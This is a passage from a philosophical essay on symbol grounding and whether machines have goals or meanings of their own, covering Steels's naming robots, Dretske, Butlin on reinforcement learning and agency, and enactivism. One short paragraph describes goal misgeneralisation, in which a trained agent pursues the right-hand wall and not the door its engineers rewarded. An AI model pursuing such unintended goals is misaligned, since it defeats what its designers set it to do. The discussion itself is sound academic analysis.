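Harnad does have an answer for living things. *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (Harnad, 2002) describes learning by trial and error as risky and time-consuming, because the consequences of putting things in the wrong category correct the learner. An animal that mistakes a toadstool for a mushroom may be poisoned, while a network that makes the same mistake in training has its connection strengths adjusted. If its trainers swapped the labels, the network would learn equally well to call toadstools edible and be no worse off, but a person taught the swapped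 labels would discover the error by eating a toadstool.

Cangelosi and Harnad (2002), in *The adaptive advantage of symbolic theft over sensorimotor toil*, simulated a world of mushrooms and foragers. Some foragers learned categories by trial and error and others from descriptions, and those that learned from descriptions always outcompeted the rest. The simulation included a form of evolution, but people chose the test for survival, as with other evolved programs, so the result doesn't show that sorting mattered to the foragers.

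Harnad set out to solve only the problem of meaning, not that of motivation, but the two may be hard to separate. Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's solution and the others they reviewed all presuppose some meaning from the start. That meaning could enter, for example, through the trainers' idea of a correct answer.

Harnad himself, drawing on Saul Kripke, discusses the word "gold." Suppose everything people had ever called "gold" turned out to be fool's gold. Harnad says "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out, and they could go on to find the real thing. So what the word ought to apply to depends partly on what its users were trying to pick out.

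Suppose that all the toadstools in the robot's training had red caps, and the robot meets a brown toadstool and calls it a mushroom. This is a mistake if its word "toadstool" means something poisonous, but not if the word means something with a red cap. The robot's past behaviour fits both meanings, as the frog's did with flies and small dark things. The trainers were trying to sort by poison, but the robot wasn't trying to avoid being poisoned, because nothing in the wood can poison it.

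## Steels's robots that invent words, and whether they solved the problem

The mushroom robot learned the word "toadstool" from people who already knew which mushrooms were poisonous. In the late 1990s, the AI researcher Luc Steels and his colleagues in Paris and Brussels tried to do without such teachers by building machines that made up their own words and agreed among themselves on what the words meant. In 2008, after about a decade of these experiments, Steels announced that researchers had solved Harnad's problem of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them.

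### The guessing game

The first large experiment, Talking Heads, used pairs of steerable cameras, each pair facing a white board with coloured geometric shapes on it. The players were computer programs called agents. An agent occupied one of the cameras for a game, and could then move over the internet to a camera in another city. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, describe a game between two agents, a speaker and a hearer:

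1. Each agent divides its camera's image into objects and measures the colour, size and position of each one.
2. The speaker picks an object and looks for a category that fits it and none of the others, such as "red" or "on the left". If it has no such category, it makes one by dividing one of its scales more finely, for example by splitting "left" into "far left" and "near left".
3. The speaker transmits the word that it associates most strongly with the category. If it has no word, it makes one up at random.
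4. The hearer looks up the word, finds an object that fits, and points its camera at it.
5. If that is the object the speaker picked, the game succeeds. Otherwise the speaker points its own camera at the right object, and the hearer stores a guess about what the word meant.

An agent might say "malewina", for example, to mean "high up, far to the left and not very red".

Every agent keeps a score for each pairing of a word with a meaning. After a successful game, both agents raise the score of the pairing they used and lower the scores of its competitors. After a failure, they lower the score of the pairing they used. Agents therefore use successful words more, which makes those words succeed more often. In one case, several words competed for the same meaning, and "wogglesplat" beat the rest over the course of 90,000 games.

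These scores also affect the agents' categories. When two categories pick out an object equally well, the speaker chooses the one with the better-established word. Categories that depend on subtle differences in light rarely spread, because the light looks different to a camera at another angle.

No agent can inspect another agent's categories, so two agents can use a word in different senses without any game failing. For example, "bozopite" had two competing meanings, "large" and "wide", and most large shapes were also wide. The agents settled on one meaning only after they had encountered enough shapes that were tall but narrow.

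### How far the agents came to agree

The first run lasted from 27 June to 3 October 1999, according to Steels's book *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015). In that time the population grew to just under 2,000 agents, which played 400,000 games. They created 8,000 words, but most never caught on. A shared vocabulary emerged within days and settled at about 100 words, including words for up, left, green and large. The agents' vocabularies and categories were never exactly the same, but they were similar enough for most purposes.

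When a camera slipped out of position and pointed at the wrong objects, the errors destroyed the vocabulary the agents had built. In a simulation with 20 agents, no language formed while pointing was unreliable, but a language that had already formed survived when pointing became unreliable again. Steels and colleagues also found that, to build a consistent vocabulary, agents had to test whether the words worked, not just keep statistics on which words went with which meanings.

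Steels's experiment goes beyond Harnad's networks because no trainer supplied the right answers. An agent that took "bozopite" to mean "wide" when most others meant "large" would eventually lose a game involving a tall, narrow shape, and the other agent would point to the shape it had meant. Seo and Thorson think that following a rule requires this kind of correction by other users.

People still influenced the result. Members of the public could teach the agents words through a website. The researchers gave every agent the same kinds of measurement and the same method of forming categories, so that one agent had a reasonable chance of guessing what another meant. Above all, they wrote the rules of the game. Steels and colleagues say that agents need shared goals and a willingness to cooperate, which the researchers simply assumed and programmed in.

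### Steels's claim

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective procedure for deciding which objects it applies to. By that definition, a robot called Shakey already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could follow an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid. But its programmers had worked out what counted as big and as a pyramid. Later robots learned such things from examples, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels thinks the meanings came from people in both cases, and that a robot has to develop its categories and symbols by itself.

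Steels argues that his robots do this. In a later version of the guessing game, humanoid robots walk up to a table and name the colour samples on it. The agents start without any colour categories or words, and invent words such as "wabado". A population of 20 agents came to succeed in almost every game. He regards success in the game as an objective test, because agents that had failed to coordinate their categories and words could succeed only by chance.

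The test does show that the agents' words carry information about colours from one agent to another without a person interpreting them. But in the same chapter, Steels writes that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, for instance for survival or for keeping a job. He adds that the problem is solved only if we understand how individuals come up with the meanings they find worthwhile. The colour of a mushroom is important to someone who might eat a poisonous one, but the colours of the samples were important to the robots only in the sense that their program made them play a game about colours.

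When Steels presented the work at a workshop, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked him, "What does it buy the agents if they align their word usage?" Steels replied that they would otherwise fail to communicate. That would be a good reason for people who wanted to communicate, but the robots communicated because they were running a script.

The language of the Talking Heads agents was also limited. A word could stand for a combination of features, but the agents never combined words into statements, so by Harnad's 1990 standard they had only a set of names. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi says research is most needed on the step from words tied directly to things to words related to one another. Steels's group has since run experiments with grammar, so the same approach may close this gap.

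### Taddeo and Floridi's condition

Taddeo and Floridi objected that Harnad's solution presupposes some meaning from the start. They turned this objection into a requirement, which they call the zero semantic commitment condition. A designer may not build meanings into the agent, and nobody who already understands meanings may supply them from outside. The agent may use its own capacities, such as sensors, memory and the ability to learn, as long as these don't already involve meaning.

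They try to meet this condition with their own proposal, action-based semantics, which starts from what a robot does. They imagine a robot, FOTOC, that consists of two machines. One drives the robot around a laboratory, and each kind of movement puts this machine into a particular internal state. The other reads that state, assigns it an unused symbol from a stock and stores the two together. Whenever a similar state comes up, it reuses the symbol.

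Suppose FOTOC turns left by 30 degrees, and later by 15 degrees. If the driving machine is too coarse to register the difference, it enters the same state both times. The naming machine is coarser still and may not distinguish left turns from right turns. If it doesn't, its symbol stands for turning in general. It treats left and right turns alike only because of how it is built, without anyone having told it that they are alike.

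The symbol's meaning is the internal state that goes with the action, whatever the action's purpose. The symbol means the same whether FOTOC turned left to avoid an obstacle, at random or by mistake. Taddeo and Floridi want to exclude purposes at this stage so that no outside standard determines the meaning.

They also explain how such agents could learn to use their symbols consistently. According to Hebb's rule, a principle from neuroscience, repeated use strengthens a connection, so a pairing of state and symbol that happens to occur more often than others would gradually become stable. To explain why agents would follow this rule without a supervisor, they imagine an artificial environment that gives more energy to agents that do. Agents with symbols could then play a version of Steels's guessing game in a world with predators. An agent that hides when another transmits its symbol for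 hiding is more likely to survive.

### Müller's dilemma

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no system could satisfy this condition and still acquire meanings. A symbol has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it. But a system without goals isn't trying to do anything, so nothing it does is a success or a failure.

This creates a dilemma for FOTOC. If it has goals, it can succeed or fail at naming its actions. But then something in it distinguishes success from failure, and Floridi had rejected other people's robots for containing something similar. If FOTOC has no goals, Müller thinks it is no better off than a sunflower turning towards the sun, which by Taddeo and Floridi's own account needs no semantic resources. His point doesn't depend on the sunflower comparison, which is slightly awkward because he also says that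 plants have goals.

If the naming machine one day gave a left turn the symbol it had always used for stopping, we would call this an error because FOTOC's designers wanted the pairings to be stable. If nobody wanted stable pairings and FOTOC itself had no use for them, this would be a change but not an error.

Taddeo and Floridi could reply that an agent may start with goals as long as these are not already meanings. Müller's premises allow this, because he thinks a system needs goals to have meanings but can have goals without meanings, as plants and single-celled organisms do. He imagines an animal that must find food and shelter and develops symbols for the things it cares about. Taddeo and Floridi's own story about predators is similar. But if they used it to explain how symbols first get their meaning, they would have to give up the claim that purposes play no part in that process.

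Müller also objects to Steels. The guessing game aims at communicative success, and Müller asks who it is a success for. The experimenters decided what would count as success, and the programmers found settings that produced it. Like Searle, he points out that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk, and he concludes that the robots only model part of what language does.

He is right about the goal. If the programmers had reversed the scoring rule, the agents would have strengthened whichever words led to the wrong shape, and they would have been no worse off. It is less clear that this deprives their words of meaning. The experimenters decided what counted as winning a game, but not whether "bozopite" would mean "large" or "wide". If a teacher makes children play a game in which they have to invent words, the words still mean something to the children.

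But the children want things outside the game, and could keep using their words to get them after the teacher left. The agents have no use for "bozopite" outside the game, so once the experimenters stop it, whether the word means "large" or "wide" matters to nobody.

### An easy problem and a hard one

Müller thinks that people use the name "symbol grounding" for several different problems, some of which are not worth solving. He proposes separating an easy problem from a hard one, as David Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain the role of meaning in a system's behaviour and to reproduce it in a machine. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all. Müller thinks that the experience of understanding is an essential part of understanding, so a solution to the hard problem would have to explain consciousness. If the hard problem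 of consciousness rests on a confusion, the hard problem of grounding may too. He recommends working on the easy problem.

He lists Steels's experiments among the answers to the easy problem. But he also lists an objection from Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, that such robots have no desires and no life to lose, and so lack the right functional organization. If that objection belongs with the easy problem, so does the question of goals. This fits what Müller says about plants, since he attributes goals to them without suggesting that they experience anything. So one can set consciousness aside and still think Steels has only part of the answer.

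### Agents with and without symbols

If symbols are useful because they help a system reach its goals, an experiment could compare how well systems do with and without them. Worgan and Damper made this comparison in *Symbolism and enactivism* (2007), using a grid of 35 by 35 cells. Each cell is either alive or dead, and at every step its state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. A simulated agent moves around the grid and can switch nearby cells between alive and dead. In one task it has to raise the proportion of living cells from 20 to 35 percent, and in another to lower it from 20 to 5 percent.

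Worgan and Damper compared three designs. An agent with *grounded symbols* starts with an empty memory, records how the density of living cells changes around it, and uses these records to predict what will happen next. An agent with *supplied symbols* works the same way but starts with a memory it filled in an earlier life in a similar environment. A *reactive agent* has no symbols and makes no predictions. When there are too many living cells, it heads for the most crowded area and kills cells there, and when there are too few, it heads for the emptiest area and revives cells there. Worgan and Damper call this reactive design "enactivist", a word other writers use for theories about living things that maintain themselves.

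The agent with grounded symbols did worse than the reactive agent between steps 50 and 225, although the difference was only marginally significant (P = 0.07). After that, the two did about equally well. Whether symbols were grounded or supplied made little difference, and a larger memory had no noticeable effect. With the standard settings, agents that predicted further ahead did worse. But prediction helped when the agent rounded its records to one decimal place instead of three, so that each record applied to more situations.

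Worgan and Damper ran each task only five times in each of three environments. They note that the cells often changed far more on their own than because of the agent, and they don't expect the results to carry over to other systems. But the reactive agent still shows that a system can do a task well without grounded symbols. Success alone is therefore poor evidence of grounding unless the task requires symbols, as Steels's game does.

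The designers chose the target for all three agents, and could have chosen 50 percent instead. So the experiment compares ways of reaching a goal but doesn't show whether any of the agents has a goal of its own. Worgan and Damper acknowledge that in almost every practical AI system the designer has to put in something that specifies or drives the behaviour.

### A robot that works out its own goals

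In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) define the first-person meaning of an event as its importance to the agent, given the agent's goals and abilities. For an event to have this meaning, the agent must have goals and recognize the event's importance. They think that a program merely follows instructions and starts without goals, so they designed algorithms that let it discover goals by observing its own behaviour.

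Botelho and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot in a car factory that welds panels to doors and then fits the doors to cars. The robot observes what each of its actions requires and what it changes. It concludes that it behaves as if it wanted the panels welded and the doors fitted, and that it has to do the welding first because it can't weld a door that is already on a car. Picking up the welding torch is meaningful to the robot as a step towards welding, and a broken welding station as an obstacle. If another robot damages the car's engine, that means nothing to it. They call these meanings "cold" because the robot has the information that something is important but doesn't feel that it is.

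They say it doesn't matter whether the robot really has goals, as long as it sees itself as having them. In effect, the robot takes Dennett's intentional stance towards itself. But Quinn's man, who turns on radios without seeing anything good in it, could also watch himself, conclude that he acts as if he wanted radios to be on, and work out that a power cut would be an obstacle. He still wouldn't see any reason to turn on a radio. A record of behaviour also includes side effects. If the welding robot scratched the paint on every door, its behaviour alone wouldn't show whether the scratches were one of its aims.

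The proposal is more promising when the agent acts on what it has learned. Botelho and colleagues built an agent that adopts the goals it has discovered and pursues them with a planning program. These goals then guide the agent's behaviour instead of only describing it. But the agent discovered them in behaviour that came from its programmers' instructions, and it adopts them because the programmers also programmed it to.

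### Why meaning depends on goals

Someone who thinks meaning is only a matter of causal connections could still deny that it requires goals. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone wants to know it. But causal connections alone don't explain how a symbol can be false. If a tree forms no ring in a very dry year, the person who counts its rings to find out how old it is makes a mistake, but the tree doesn't.

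A symbol can be false only if it is supposed to indicate something, and what it is supposed to indicate seems to depend on what it is for. A word in the guessing game is supposed to lead the hearer to the right shape. When the purpose is somebody else's, as with Dennett's drinks machine, the meaning depends on that person too.

So if a robot's symbols are to have meanings that don't depend on outside interpreters, at least some of its goals can't depend on them either. A court interpreter translates what the court wants and still understands the words, but she learned her language as a child who wanted things for herself. A robot would likewise need some goal of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether it could get one by learning or would first need to be something that has to keep itself going.

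## Game-playing programs and the claim that learning gives a system goals

The agents in Steels's guessing game learned what to call things, but their programmers had already decided what they would do with the words. The philosopher Fred Dretske was interested in a different kind of learning, in which a system comes to act on the information its internal states carry about the world. He thought a system could act for a reason only if it had learned to.

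Sandis applies Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes to robots. Dretske illustrates the distinction in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, turning up the volume. Dretske thought that a person's reasons are structuring causes of her behaviour. Events in her nerves trigger her arm's movement, and her reasons explain why those events came to move it.

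### A bird and its red pellets

Suppose a bird comes across some red pellets, pecks at one and likes the taste. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, and after a few such meals that state starts to make the bird peck. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sums up what Dretske requires in three conditions:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment.
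2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

The bird meets all three. Pecking became linked to this particular visual state because the state occurred when red pellets were present. Dretske says the state is now the bird's belief that a red pellet is in front of it. He identifies the bird's desire for the taste with its tendency to form such links when they lead to that taste.

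Before the bird learned anything, the state only indicated red pellets, as tree rings indicate a tree's age. Learning gave the state the function of indicating them, which it can fail to perform. If someone scatters red beads and the bird pecks at one, the bird has made a mistake, whether or not anyone is watching.

This is a form of teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on its history. That history can be learning, as with the bird, or natural selection. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies, the same pattern in a frog today represents flies. Dennett doubted that a frog's history could settle whether the pattern represents flies or small dark things in general. But if teleosemantics is right, a system can have meanings of its own without an interpreter or consciousness.

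Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that on this account a state acquires its meaning too late to explain behavior. The state has its function only once it is already making the bird peck, so the function can't explain why it came to do so. The explanation must be the earlier fact that the state was correlated with red pellets. This is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted to show that we do things because of what our beliefs mean. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the bird can get something wrong, because pecking at the bead is a mistake whether or not Ludwig is right.

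### An image classifier and an Atari player

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, AlexNet gave every category a probability, and the training program adjusted the network's connections to make the correct label more likely. After enough images, a pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlated with pictures of pandas and caused it to answer "panda". Training had preserved the link between the pattern and the answer because of that correlation.

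So AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has the function of classifying images, but something can have a function without being an agent. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood.

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct answer for each input. The system's answers do not affect which inputs come next, so if AlexNet mistakes a panda for a badger, the next picture is the same as it would have been otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number, called the reward, that does not specify which act was right, and the system's acts affect the situation it faces next.

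Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the pixels on the screen, had the same controls as a human player, and got its reward from changes in the score. It learned each game separately, and lost the ability to play one when its engineers trained it on another.

In many games, a player has to take steps that earn no points in order to score later. Suppose a player must fetch a key, which scores nothing, and then use it to open a door, which scores 10 points and ends the game. A system that learned only from immediate rewards would never learn that the key was worth fetching.

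DQN solves this problem with a method called Q-learning. It estimates a value, Q(s, a), for taking act *a* in situation *s*. This is the total reward it can expect from that act and everything it does afterwards. After each act, it computes an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the value of the best act in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The error is the difference between the new estimate of the act's value and the old one. The system changes the old estimate by a fraction of this error, and that fraction is called the learning rate.

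Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all the estimates start at 0. In the first game, the system happens to fetch the key. It gets no reward, and its estimate for opening the door is still 0, so the error is 0 and the estimates don't change. Then it opens the door and gets 10 points. The error is 10, and the estimate for opening the door rises by half of that, to 5.

In the second game, fetching the key still earns nothing, but it now leads to a situation where the best act has a value of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for fetching the key rises to 2.25.

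| Game | Value of fetching the key | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many games | 9 | 10 |

If there is also a coin next to the key, and taking it earns 3 points immediately but ends the game, the system's estimate for the coin can never rise above 3. After three games with the key, a system that chooses the act with the highest estimated value will leave the coin and fetch the key, although the key has never earned it a point.

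AlexNet could not have learned this, because nothing in its feedback connected one picture with the next. Butlin concludes that learning makes a system an agent only if the learning is *sensitive to instrumental value*. He means that information about how the system's outputs lead to new inputs must influence the learning, which must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole period of interaction. On his account, a system that meets this condition has a goal as well as parts with functions, because it takes the whole system to fetch the key and then open the door.

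The condition excludes some systems one might expect it to include. According to Butlin, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices never change the situation it faces. By that reasoning, Dretske's bird may not be an agent either if the pellets are lying on the ground and it eats each one as soon as it pecks. Butlin can reply that the way the bird learns is what matters, and that the same kind of learning could teach it to lift a lid to get at the pellets. That seems right about birds, but it is a little odd that eating a pellet counts as pursuing a goal only in a creature that could also have learned to lift the lid.

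DQN has no physical body, but Butlin's account does not require one. A system's outputs must change its later inputs, which can happen in a simulated game as well as in a physical environment. A robot vacuum cleaner with a fixed docking threshold has a body, but if it learns nothing, it has no goal in Butlin's sense.

### Looking ahead

Even if DQN has a goal, it is hard to see what reason it could have for fetching the key. It fetches the key because that action has the highest estimated value, and Q-learning doesn't require DQN to represent that the key opens the door.

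The difference shows if opening the door earns no points after the third game. In the fourth game, the system fetches the key as before, and its estimate for doing so rises from 4.5 to about 6.2, because its estimate for opening the door is still 8.75. It then opens the door and gets nothing. If it has already learned that the coin is worth about 3 points and always chooses the act with the highest estimate, it will fetch the key four times without earning any points before it takes the coin.

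Other systems learn a model of their environment and use it to look ahead. Butlin describes one such algorithm, R-Max, which keeps one table of what each act leads to and another of how much reward to expect in each situation. To choose an act, it works through every sequence of acts up to a fixed length and takes the first act of the sequence with the highest expected reward. Once the reward table shows that opening the door earns nothing, the next calculation favours the coin.

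AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go, can't work through every sequence of moves because there are too many. It learned by playing against itself which moves were promising and which positions tended to lead to a win, and it uses these estimates to decide which sequences to explore. It may sacrifice a knight if its search shows that taking the knight would expose the opponent's king to checkmate, but it may keep the knight if a pawn on another square would block the checkmate.

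In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems which search ahead through a model in this way can do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. He says they represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". AlphaZero represents the fact that the sacrifice leads to checkmate, which counts in favour of the move, and it would have played differently if its search had found otherwise.

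Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it merely plans with a model its programmer supplied. This would exclude a chess program whose programmers had written both the rules and the method of judging positions. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, but it learned to judge positions for itself. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that can also play Atari games, is a clearer case of an agent by this standard because it learned its own model of the effects of its moves.

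*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. AlphaZero would meet this definition, but DQN apparently would not, although Butlin counts DQN as a minimal agent.

Looking ahead also removes part of another difficulty that Ludwig raised for Dretske. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want. A person who believes they have been insulted may hit the offender, insult them back or do nothing. Dretske's bird has only a state that makes it peck, and Ludwig doubts that reinforcing links between a state and an act could ever produce a state that combines with others to guide action, as a belief does. But R-Max's record that the key leads to the door is not tied to any one act. The system uses it to fetch the key when the door brings a large reward and to leave the key when the door brings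 none.

### Degrees of agency

Leonard Dung disagrees with Butlin about reasons. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, he argues that no single property makes something an agent, and measures agency on five dimensions instead. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, so it may make no sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent overall.

| Dimension | What it measures | Programs that play games |
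|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system seeks out certain states in many situations and despite disturbances | Present, and higher if the system compares the outcomes of possible acts |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts acting without a prompt and relies on what it has learned | Present in programs that learn to play |
| Efficacy | Whether its acts affect the world without anyone's help | Low, because the world they affect is virtual |
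| Planning | Whether it learns to take steps that pay off later, and how far ahead | Present at least minimally in reinforcement learning |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons | In doubt |

The minimal form of goal-directedness is the kind we identify by taking Dennett's intentional stance, and even bacteria have it. The higher form requires the system to represent how good an outcome is separately from which acts lead to it, and to use both representations to choose. Dung thinks Butlin has described only this higher form, and that it falls short of acting for reasons.

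Dung's worry is that the parts of a person's brain that control movement also calculate the likely results of different movements, yet we wouldn't call these calculations her reasons. She can't think about them or become aware of them. Dung says the states behind an act have to belong to the system as a whole to count as reasons.

Dung suggests two conditions that would together be enough for a system to act for reasons. The first is that the system has beliefs, meaning states that carry information, that can combine with one another and with different desires, and that the system revises in light of new evidence. The second is that it can think about its reasons *as* reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung says that some present or near-future systems that plan with a learned model might conceivably meet the first condition. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without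 meeting the second.

The comparison with movement does less damage than it seems to to the claim that AlphaZero has reasons. We don't treat a calculation in a person's motor system as her reason, because it is cut off from her other beliefs and wants. AlphaZero has no other beliefs and wants, so its search isn't cut off in this way. The comparison leaves open whether the reasons could belong to AlphaZero as a whole or whether there is no subject to have them.

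Dung's second condition is close to the Kantian standard, which Okrent argued cannot stand alone because it leads to a regress. If an agent can act on some reasons without reflecting on them, a planner's reasons might be of this kind.

But AlphaZero responds to a very narrow range of reasons. It can weigh the loss of a knight against an attack on the king because both affect its chances of winning, but it can't take into account that its opponent is a child who has lost six games in a row. Many adults would treat that as a reason to play less ruthlessly.

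### Why learning should count and design should not

Butlin follows Dretske in requiring a history of learning. According to Butlin, Dennett challenged Dretske on this point in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), asking why evolution or design couldn't produce the link between the world, an internal state and an act instead.

One argument for requiring learning is that without it too many things would count as agents. A thermostat contains a state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something in it must track the season. Few people would say that thought governs either. But this shows only that a thermostat lacks something, which might be flexibility or foresight rather than learning. Butlin also suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers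 knew. He admits there is more to say in defence of the learning requirement, and grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument.

Butlin reports that Dretske took the role of learning so seriously that in 1993 he called genuine artificial intelligence impossible. Dretske argued that intelligence has to come from learning and that whatever comes from learning isn't artificial. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) replies by distinguishing between acquiring a state that already represents something and having a state that later comes to represent something. Engineers could therefore preload a machine with states that were bound to acquire particular meanings once it was in use.

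Butlin also accepts a strange consequence of this requirement. Suppose that engineers record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The second network plays exactly as DQN does, but on Butlin's view it isn't an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to the later effects of its actions. He also holds that "swampman", an imaginary replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, is not an agent at first, because he has never learned anything.

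Ludwig finds this kind of result unbelievable. If you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still say you opened the window because you wanted fresh air.

The problem arises in practice with computers, because engineers can copy a trained network from one machine to another. The new copy hasn't learned anything itself. Butlin could say that it inherits the original's history, since what the original learned determined its connections. But what DQN learned also determined the behaviour of the network that imitates it. Butlin objects that the imitator's own training took no account of the later effects of acts. The same objection applies to the copy, because copying a file takes no account of those effects either.

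A system's history explains where its standard of success comes from better than it explains whether the system can respond to reasons now. A duplicate of AlphaZero that came about by chance would find the same checkmate by the same search, and it would give up the knight because it had found that checkmate. But it would have no past that makes winning, rather than losing, what it is supposed to do.

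*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a different source for that standard. It argues that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and calls this a deployment function. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is the chatbot's function, even if it learned by predicting the next word. The function of a part of the system is whatever that part does to help the system perform its deployment function.

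A part can have a function even if the engineers don't know what it does. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but the paper holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, because forming plates is how the minerals served the builders' purpose. Likewise, a part of a neural network can represent something, and misrepresent it, even if no one intended that part to represent anything.

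The paper mainly argues that researchers who study the insides of AI models usually want to know how well the models will do the jobs people now use them for. This is a good reason to care about deployment functions, but a model's learning history also helps explain why it fails at its job. If a system learned to play in levels where the door was always on the right, that history may explain why it can't find a door on the left. And functions that depend on users give a machine only derived meaning, like the meaning of the states in Dennett's drinks machine.

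### Whose goal is the reward?

DQN's engineers decided that a higher score would count as success. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no amount of learning can let a system override a decision like this. An agent that gets more reward for cheese than for grapes may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to which. But if it knows what its acts lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward determines what counts as an improvement. Engineers could add a second reward that guided changes to the first, but then they would have to set the second one.

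Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't truly morally responsible for what it does. Sripada also thinks it plausible that human beings are reinforcement learners, with biology in place of the engineers, and says that if we are, we aren't responsible either. As with Dennett's survival robot, someone who is sure that people have goals of their own could instead conclude that machines can have them too.

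DQN's reward remains the game score throughout, but people seem able to come to care about things that their initial rewards didn't specify. Sripada describes a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Biology may have made him enjoy his father's company and displays of athletic skill, but he became attached to the Lions in particular by watching games with his father and friends.

Even so, a system can learn to seek something other than what its engineers reward. A system trained only in levels with the door on the right may learn to go right, which earns just as much reward as going to the door. If the engineers then put the door on the left, the system may jump over pits and climb ladders to reach the right-hand wall, and stay there.

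Nobody wanted the system to reach the wall, so this can't be a goal it took over from its engineers. The system also overcomes obstacles to get there, unlike the vacuum cleaner that docks at 30 percent because of a fault. But on Butlin's account its goal is more reward, so going to the wall is a mistake. The training history doesn't clearly settle which description is correct, because going right always meant going to the door during training. The mushroom robot's word "toadstool" had the same problem when every toadstool in its training had a red cap.

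Butlin's account answers one of Okrent's arguments. Okrent said that a reward can't be just whatever reinforces behaviour, because then everything a creature did as a result of its training would be correct. In reinforcement learning, a system can take the coin because earlier rewards reinforced taking it, and still be doing the wrong thing by the standard of total reward.

But something has to make total reward the standard. Butlin says that learning always has a function, which comes either from natural selection or from its designers. The bird learns as it does because learning helped its ancestors survive, and DQN does because engineers wanted a program that got high scores. If they had subtracted 10 points for opening the door, DQN would have learned to leave it shut and been no worse off, whereas a bird that learned to prefer poisonous pellets would die. Some researchers have tried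 to narrow this gap by tying a system's rewards to simulated bodily needs. Enactivists think training can't give a system a goal of its own unless the system has to keep itself going. Butlin sets their theories aside because they are more specifically about living things.

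## Di Paolo's light-seeking robot and the claim that goals need self-maintenance

Between 1986 and 1991, Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at MIT built a series of robots that behaved rather like insects. Earlier robots such as Shakey used a model of their surroundings to make a plan, then carried it out. Brooks thought a robot could do without the model, because it could sense the world directly at any moment. He built each controller in layers that all ran at once. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

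Another of the robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. One part of its controller used a laser to find a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm reached out whenever the wheels stopped, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. Anyone watching would have said Herbert was trying to get the can.

Schank's programs had only words about hamburgers. Herbert handled real cans, but it had no more use for them than the programs had for hamburgers. In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland complained, "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was writing about programs for understanding language, but his complaint also applies to Herbert. If people had stopped leaving cans on their desks, it would have searched until its battery ran flat and been no worse off.

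Brooks himself came to suspect that researchers had all overlooked "some organizing principle of biological systems", because even insects were more robust and flexible than any robot (quoted in Froese and Ziemke, 2009, *Enactive artificial intelligence*). Froese and Ziemke think the principle is that a living thing has to keep producing itself to exist. This idea is central to enactivism, the view that mind and goals arise from the activity of a system that produces and maintains itself.

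### The robot with swapped sensors

People who wear goggles that distort their vision move clumsily at first but eventually adapt. Evolution can hardly have prepared them for goggles in particular. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had suggested a more general mechanism. A living thing has to keep certain internal variables within limits, and when one goes outside them, the organism changes its own inner workings until the variable comes back.

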